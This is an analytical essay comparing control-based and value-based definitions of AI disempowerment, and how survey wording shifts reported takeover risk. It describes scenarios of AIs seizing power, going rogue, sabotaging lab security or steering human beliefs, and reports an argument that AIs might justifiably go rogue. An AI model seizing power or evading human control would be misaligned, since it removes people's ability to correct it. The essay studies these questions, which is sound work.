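An AI that takes power from humans and rules benevolently counts as a catastrophe under every control-based wording in the table and under none of the value-based ones. Carlsmith's full argument and Christiano's definition of takeover both require AI systems to gain power, but they exclude this case because the AI uses its power well.

The wordings based on human control differ on whether it is a catastrophe if people choose to hand control to AI. It is one under the displacement question, the International AI Safety Report and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because their only test is whether humans can still overrule AI. Greenblatt's conditions exclude cases where the AI is aligned and people appointed it as their successor and don't regret doing so.

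In his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says an AI "goes rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended. He defines a loss of control as rogue AIs becoming the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. He explicitly excludes voluntary transfers of power, provided that nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made them. He contrasts rogue AI power with everything else, including rule by AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control.

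The wordings differ most on gradual displacement. Under Carlsmith's definition it isn't a loss of control, because no AI goes rogue, although he says such a transfer can still be bad. His idea of a voluntary transfer is hard to apply, since each firm chooses to replace its own staff but nobody chooses the overall result. Gradual displacement does count under Greenblatt's conditions, because nobody intended the AIs to be humanity's successors. The EU code and the Safety Report fit it badly, as they concern particular systems rather than society as a whole. Under most of the value-based wordings, the answer depends on whether people end up poor or comfortable.

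Almost all the interesting cells are unclear for the AI Impacts questions that Grace and colleagues used, and for the version in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The criteria for administrative disempowerment also give mostly unclear answers, but that is because they are precise about bank accounts, votes and passports, and the scenarios leave open what happens to those.

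### The price of counting deaths

A test of deaths and economic output does not count benevolent AI rule as a catastrophe, because nobody dies and the economy grows. A supporter of the value-based reading would want that result, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe does not count hostile rule over survivors either.

A threshold for deaths can also classify two almost equally bad futures differently. Suppose two hostile AIs each take over a world of 8 billion people and permanently imprison the survivors in the same conditions. One leaves 500 million alive and the other 300 million. Only the second meets the 95% threshold, which allows at most 400 million survivors.

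Carlsmith anticipated this problem in his 2021 report, where he encouraged others to write more precise versions of his premises but warned that too much precision can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". Adding a measure of well-being, as the institute did in its survey of six harms, makes hostile AI rule count as a catastrophe again without including benevolent rule, as long as the survivors can report honestly on their lives.

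### The case for the control-based reading

An irrevocable transfer of power removes the chance to correct mistakes. In the rough notes that became his 2025 essay of the same name, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a successful alignment project might build a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on further reflection. Such an AI could safely reshape the galaxies without letting any human stop it.

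Carlsmith points out that the builders of a benevolent AI ruler would have to foresee every way the AI might go wrong as it improved itself, including every point where they would later wish they could intervene, and solve all these problems in advance. If they missed one, they couldn't try again. He calls letting AI take over and trying to make the result benign an "extremely risky strategy" that people should treat as a last resort.

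The builders could also be wrong about what is good. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is very uncertain about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The commenter doesn't want humanity to bet the universe on any one metaethical theory yet. If nobody can overrule the AI, humans whose moral views improve can change course only if the AI agrees.

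This is a strong argument against handing over power, but a weaker one for calling benevolent rule a catastrophe. In the test scenarios the AI governs well, so people's inability to correct it never matters. The argument applies better to the moment of takeover, when nobody knows how the AI will behave. If a catastrophe is a large loss of expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose, then a takeover by an AI that people had good reason to distrust could be a catastrophe when it happened, even if everything later went well.

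Carlsmith also doubts that a good future requires so much control. Parents and governments have never been able to determine what later generations will value, and people don't usually conclude that this ruins the future. He suggests that people might extend some of this tolerance to a future that AIs shape.

A different argument is that self-government matters in itself. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases it on the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's work. In this tradition, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person never uses it. A superintelligent AI would have this power over everyone. Sparrow compares its subjects to pets, who remain pets however kind their owners are. His argument applies whether the AI seizes power or people hand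 it over, because an AI that people appointed could still interfere with them once they had lost the means to dismiss it.

One objection is that an all-powerful God would have the same power over people, and it isn't obvious that God's existence would make their lives worse. The argument also doesn't show how bad the loss of freedom is. Bales thinks power over people can be domination even when it benefits them, but he says one must then weigh the harm against the benefits. A person could agree with Sparrow that a benevolent AI would dominate humanity and still prefer a world without disease or war.

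Republican freedom also doesn't necessarily require human control. In a footnote, Bales imagines AI systems that set up institutions to limit what any of them can do to people. If those limits held, people might escape domination even though AI still decided the direction of civilization. Sparrow's argument therefore supports constraints on whoever holds power more directly than giving humans the final say.

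The third argument for the control-based reading is that control is easier to observe than value. It is easier, but by less than it first appears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that someone would still have to specify the features to measure.

Carlsmith describes cases in which it is hard to tell whether an AI has gone rogue. In one, a company's rules for its AI imply that it should lie about its own safety features when a terrorist questions it. The company never thought about terrorists when it wrote the rules, so it isn't clear whether it intended the lie. It can also be hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Carlsmith expects the stakes in such borderline cases to be lower usually, but allows that some could matter enormously.

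Control tests can also miss AI influence that leaves every institution in place. Bales notes that AI could steer civilization by shaping what people believe and want. People could still vote and reach the off switch, but they would never choose to turn the AI off.

The value-based reading also has a measurement problem. In a footnote on Ord's definition, Carlsmith considers measuring humanity's potential by the best future still open to it. A totalitarian regime or a hostile AI could create a wonderful future if it wanted to, so in one sense that future remains open and no potential has been lost, even if the ruler is unlikely to choose it. To avoid this result, anyone applying the definition has to consider what the ruler will probably do, which means estimating who has control and what they want.

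### The case for the value-based reading

The simplest argument for the value-based reading is that a catastrophe has to be bad. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024) started an online discussion of a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In that discussion, Matthew Barnett objected that Dung's idea of disempowerment covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep humans poor and oppressed forever.

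Barnett considers the comfortable future acceptable and more or less expects it by default. He complained that a vague definition lets an author show that one outcome or the other will happen, then imply that the result is terrible. Dung conceded that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thought both conclusions would be significant, though ethically different, and that the ambiguity affected only his premise that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with humans should find the comfortable version much more likely than the oppressive one.

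Barnett expects compromise because war usually costs more than trade, even between parties who don't care about each other. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that each side will refuse any deal worse than what it thinks it could win by fighting. He gave an example in which the AIs believe they have a 99% chance of winning and the humans believe they have a 50% chance. If the winner takes everything and each side cares only about its expected share, their demands add up to 149%. No deal can then satisfy both unless they expect a war to destroy about a third of what they are fighting over:

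1 − 1 / 1.49 ≈ 33%

This dispute is about how likely the comfortable future is, so it doesn't affect Barnett's point about definitions. Someone who considers that future very unlikely can still see that it differs from oppression.

A second argument is that humans may knowingly choose to share power with AIs or hand it over. Carlsmith thinks people might do so because AI is useful, for instance as a company's chief executive, or because AIs deserve rights, resources and a part in politics. He says that alignment research has focused too much on the danger that voluntarily empowered AIs will produce a bad outcome, and has confused it with the danger that AIs will seize power. A definition based on human "dominance" over other beings is especially vulnerable to this argument, because it could count a fair settlement with conscious AIs as disempowerment.

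Carlsmith doesn't adopt a purely value-based definition, but he questions whether preventing a loss of control is always good. If AIs are moral patients, whose interests matter for their own sake, some human efforts to control them could be unjust, and the AIs might be justified in going rogue. He still assumes that humans should at least know how to prevent rogue behaviour, and treats how they should use that ability as a separate question.

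In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett takes the appeal to value further. He suggests that people often expect unaligned AIs to create a worthless future because they picture a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If these AIs had richer lives and aims, their civilization might be valuable even if humans had little part in it. This view goes well beyond defending benevolent rule, so someone can reject it and still think that an AI that serves people well isn't a catastrophe.

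If Yudkowsky's Sovereign worked perfectly, humans would get the future they would want on reflection but permanently lose the final say. A wording based only on control would count even this success as disempowerment, just as it would count a takeover by an AI that tortured its subjects.

### Where the readings agree in practice

On either reading, people who build AI today have good reason to keep it under human control. Even someone who cares only about how good the future is can want an off switch, because nobody knows how to confirm that an AI would rule well. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says that humans could in principle plan for a good future without human control, but that this would be very hard to achieve. It also says the results would probably be especially bad if humans lost control by accident.

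Deliberately giving AIs power can also make it easier for them to seize more. Carlsmith describes a range of cases, from an AI with almost no power that escapes from a secure laboratory and takes over, to AIs that already run the companies, courts and armies with everyone's agreement and only then go rogue. An AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily. So someone who doesn't object to benevolent AI rule should still worry about each step that would leave humans helpless if the AI turned out not to be benevolent.

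A seizure of power is also a reason to distrust the AI that carries it out. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* considers whether AIs that seize power would have worse values than AIs in general. It argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on its respect for cooperation, law and freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. An AI with excellent goals might therefore still take over, but doing so would show that it was willing to override everyone else.

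For these reasons, supporters of both readings could accept Carlsmith's near-term aim. He wants humans to keep trying to understand their situation and shape it themselves, with AIs as honest and capable assistants, before they decide whether to hand over more. The disagreement would matter later, if people had AIs they trusted as rulers and had to decide whether to give up the power to overrule them.

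The choice of wording could matter sooner if the alternative to AI rule were a human dictator. Carlsmith thinks the future could be better under a rogue AI with good values than under some human dictators. Most of the control-based wordings in the table would count rule by that AI as a disaster, but would not count a dictator's permanent regime as a loss of control.

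## How much the wording changes the reported probabilities

Switching from a value-based to a control-based definition of "disempowerment" can double a survey's headline probability or leave it almost unchanged. The size of the change depends mostly on how likely respondents think it is that AI will permanently take charge and people will live well under it.

In a hypothetical survey, all respondents agree on the probability of each of the seven test scenarios. The organizers ask for the total probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but don't define disempowerment.

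| Scenario | Probability | Control-based reader counts | Value-based reader counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2. Hostile AI rule with survivors | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3. Benevolent rule that nobody authorized | 1% | 1% | – |
| 4. Deliberate handover to an aligned AI | 10% | 10% | – |
| 5. Gradual displacement | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| 6. Permanent human regime | 3% | – | – |
| 7. Advisers that humans can dismiss | 69% | – | – |
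| Total | 100% | 28% | 13% |

Value-based readers count half the probability of gradual displacement as disempowerment because they expect people to end up poor in half of those futures and comfortable in the rest. Neither kind of reader counts the human regime, since some humans still hold power. Counting it would add 3 percentage points to both answers, so the gap between them would stay the same.

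If 40% of respondents read the question by control, the mean answer is:

(0.40 × 28%) + (0.60 × 13%) = 19%

The median is 13% because most people gave that answer. If 60% instead interpret the question in terms of control, the mean rises to 22% and the median to 28%. A newspaper comparing the two medians could report that experts' fear of AI had more than doubled, even though none of them had changed their mind about the future.

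Real respondents have different beliefs, which spreads out their answers, so the median would usually move less than this. But because many people answer in round numbers, a small shift can still push the median from 5% to 10%, as may have happened between the last two AI Impacts surveys.

In this example, the deliberate handover accounts for 10 of the 15 points between the two answers and the benevolent usurper for only 1, so the total depends much more on whether consent matters than on whether the usurper counts. A control-based reader who doesn't count power that people freely gave away would answer 18%.

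The ambiguity has little effect on the answers of people who consider benevolent rule unlikely. Suppose everyone still gives extinction 4% and hostile rule 5%, but gives the usurper 0.1%, the handover 0.4% and gradual displacement 1%. Control-based readers then answer 10.5% and value-based readers 9.5%. Raising the share of control-based readers from 40% to 60% moves the mean only from 9.9% to 10.1%.

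### What real forecasts suggest

No published survey seems to have asked the same people for both totals. The closest evidence comes from forecasters who answered several questions about bad outcomes from AI. The ratios between their answers roughly show how much the definition of the outcome can change the reported probability.

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the same participants estimated the probabilities of an existential catastrophe, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined it, and of two broader outcomes. The table shows how many times higher each group's median was for each broader outcome than for existential catastrophe.

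| Broader outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 1.6 | 8 |
| At least one of six serious harms | 1.75 | 63 |

The skeptics' ratios are large mainly because their forecasts for existential catastrophe were tiny. Asking about the six harms instead raised the concerned group's median by about twice as many percentage points as it raised the skeptics'.

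The two groups also had different harms in mind. In two of the six harms, most people survive but rate their lives very badly. The skeptics' medians for these two add up to about 85% of their median for all six, compared with about 9% for the concerned group. Medians for separate harms don't have to add up to the median for all of them, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the skeptics worried mostly about misery and the concerned group mostly about death.

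A ratio of 63 is also less impressive because very small probabilities are unstable. One skeptic found that working through Carlsmith's premises gave a probability about a hundredth of their direct forecast, though they thought both questions had the same intent. They said they had been hedging upwards, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Another skeptic's final forecast was a hundred times their first, and they admitted that their last revision had "very little in the way of logic".

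One concerned participant put 55% on existential catastrophe and another 10% on an AI takeover without extinction. Counting both would raise their answer to 65%, only about 1.2 times as high.

FRI's 2022 tournament gives somewhat higher ratios. The median AI expert thought AI was 4 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period as to cause extinction, and the median superforecaster thought it was between 5 and 6 times as likely. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests three ways AI could kill that many people without causing extinction. Humans might fight an AI and win, an AI might cause a disaster without being capable enough to kill everyone, or an AI might defeat humans and let the survivors go on living in some form. Only the last is disempowerment, and the forecasts don't show how much of the gap between the two probabilities it accounts for.

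Ryan Greenblatt thinks FRI's definition covers about a quarter of the risk he assigns to existential catastrophe from takeover. In his notes for Redwood Research, he gives a similar fraction for the chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to literal extinction, which makes a takeover about four times as likely as extinction caused by one.

That factor depends heavily on whether the AI would care at all about keeping people alive. A commenter who put the chance of this at 10–15% would expect extinction in most of the remaining cases. If it followed in all of them, takeover would be less than 1.2 times as likely as extinction from takeover:

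1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

Greenblatt writes that this disagreement probably shouldn't much affect what people do, because on typical views a takeover would be terrible whether it had a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone using a forecast of takeover to estimate the chance of extinction.

These ratios mostly compare death with survival in bad conditions. The only ratio from FRI's study that involves control comes from the question about when AI will displace humans as the main force in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045, which suggests a probability of at least 50% by then, at least 2.5 times the group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100.

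This is weak evidence about benevolent rule. FRI's definition of catastrophe leaves out hostile AI rule over a large surviving population, so hostile rule could account for some of the gap. Both figures are also medians, and one person in the group gave no date, so the two figures may reflect different people's views.

The question about displacement also asked for a year instead of a probability. A participant who thought AI had a 40% chance of ever displacing humans, most likely in the 2040s, might have answered 2045 when FRI would have expected "never". People could also agree that AI had become the "primary force" in the world while believing humans could still overrule it.

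Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reaches a similar result from past events that might resemble an AI takeover or extinction. His starting estimates for how much of the world AI will control are far higher than his estimates of the probability of human extinction, and he expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall in between. But an expected degree of control is different from a probability of losing control. If AI were certain to gain exactly 30% of the world's power, its expected degree of control would be 30%, yet humans might never be at risk of losing the final say. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and doesn't recommend treating its results as conclusive.

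People who are already worried about AI seem to give probabilities 1.2 to 4 times as high when asked about a broader outcome instead of extinction. Benevolent rule by AI probably accounts for only part of the increase.

### Other sources of error

Asking people for odds instead of percentages can change their answers by far more than a factor of two or four. FRI also surveyed the public about extinction. Some people answered in percentages, while others saw example odds for unlikely events and answered in odds. The estimates in odds were lower by a factor of nearly a million, a difference that would turn a 5% risk into roughly 1 in 20 million.

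In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about why answers in percentages and odds differed. One pointed out that people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, while everyday percentages are usually between 5% and 95%. Someone who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely might therefore answer "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds. Another reader thought the examples shown to respondents had a larger effect than the format, and proposed testing this by showing some people percentages for rare events, such as death by lightning, and others odds for common ones, such as a coin landing on tails.

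Nobody knows how strongly this affects experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. Even a tenfold change in AI researchers' answers would be larger than the effect of counting benevolent rule in either of the invented examples above. AI Impacts asks for percentages, so its figures could be too high, though the experiment doesn't show which format gives more accurate answers.

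Question format also affects forecasts of when AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 for the second group.

The time people spend on a question can also affect their answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would change their forecasts if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. This was among the events that would worry the concerned group most when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but when they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would make them less worried. Individual answers varied widely, with one person giving a 90% chance of catastrophe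 after such incidents and another giving 6%.

#### Who answers

The choice of participants can affect the reported probability much more than the definition does. Using the same definition of existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. This ratio is unusually large because FRI selected the groups for their disagreement. But even in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about 8 times the superforecasters'.

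Alexander makes a similar comparison with Metaculus. In summer 2022 its forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, at 30%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. He suspects the difference is because Metaculus is popular with people who worry about existential risk. Over roughly the next year, the site's estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%, so the date of a survey can matter about as much as its wording.

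Non-response can have a similar effect. AI Impacts heard from 15% of the researchers it could reach in 2023. Suppose the respondents' average was 16%, and the people who didn't reply would have averaged 8%. The average for everyone would then be:

(0.15 × 16%) + (0.85 × 8%) = 9.2%

The published mean would be about 1.7 times too high, an error about as large as the ambiguity in the first invented example. The survey's checks found no sign that people with a special interest in the subject were skewing the results, which makes a gap this large less likely. The checks can't rule it out, because they compare only people who answered the survey.

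A higher response rate still leaves a lot of room for error. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 129 of about 180 people answered beforehand and 113 answered afterwards, but the main results cover only the 89 whose before and after answers could be matched. Of those 89, 57% initially put the risk at 40% or higher. The share for the whole audience could have been anywhere from 28% to 79%, depending on what the other 91 or so thought.

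A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore more likely to take extinction seriously. Nobody seems to have tested this, and one participant who became less active blamed the workload.

### What respondents thought they were answering

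The 40% and 60% shares in the first example are invented, because no published study appears to have asked respondents systematically how they understood "disempowerment". AI Impacts hasn't reported how its test participants interpreted the word. A few people who work on existential risk have explained their readings in written comments. Some count a future as disempowerment only if human values have lost their influence over it, while others count a permanent loss of control even if it might not make the future bad.

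Defining the word wouldn't guarantee that everyone used the definition. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether machines could do every job, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them, but they suspect from testing their questions that some people still answered about adoption. On a question about what drives AI progress, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the researchers wondered whether those respondents had misunderstood it.

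A short follow-up question could settle much of this. Respondents could mark which of several described futures they had counted in their probability. Comparing these choices with the probabilities would show how many people use each reading, and whether those who count benevolent rule give higher probabilities.

### Quoting a joint figure as a risk of extinction

People who report these surveys often make the simpler mistake of presenting the probability of extinction or disempowerment as the probability of extinction alone. In the first invented example, extinction has a probability of 4%. A journalist who reported the value-based answer of 13% as the risk of extinction would overstate that risk by a factor of more than 3, and one who reported the control-based answer of 28% would overstate it by a factor of 7. Both errors are larger than the difference between the two readings, which is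 a factor of about 2.

Grace and colleagues describe their own survey results inconsistently. The table caption and section heading for the results refer only to human extinction, but the abstract describes "outcomes as bad as human extinction", which is much closer to the value-based reading. Someone who read only the heading would get a different idea of what the researchers had forecast from someone who read only the abstract.

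The Harvard paper also calls the 2023 items "extinction-risk questions" and compares its own audience's answers with those from 2023, although both sets of answers cover disempowerment as well. Its abstract mentions "extinction or severe disempowerment" but omits the requirement that disempowerment be permanent.

Readers can make the same mistake with estimates of existential risk, which also combine extinction with other outcomes. Alexander writes that Toby Ord gave a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, over the next hundred years. A commenter on FRI's announcement labels Ord's estimates correctly and points out that his risk of extinction should be lower. If half of Ord's 16% were for futures with survivors, for example, his estimate for extinction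 would be eight times the superforecasters'.
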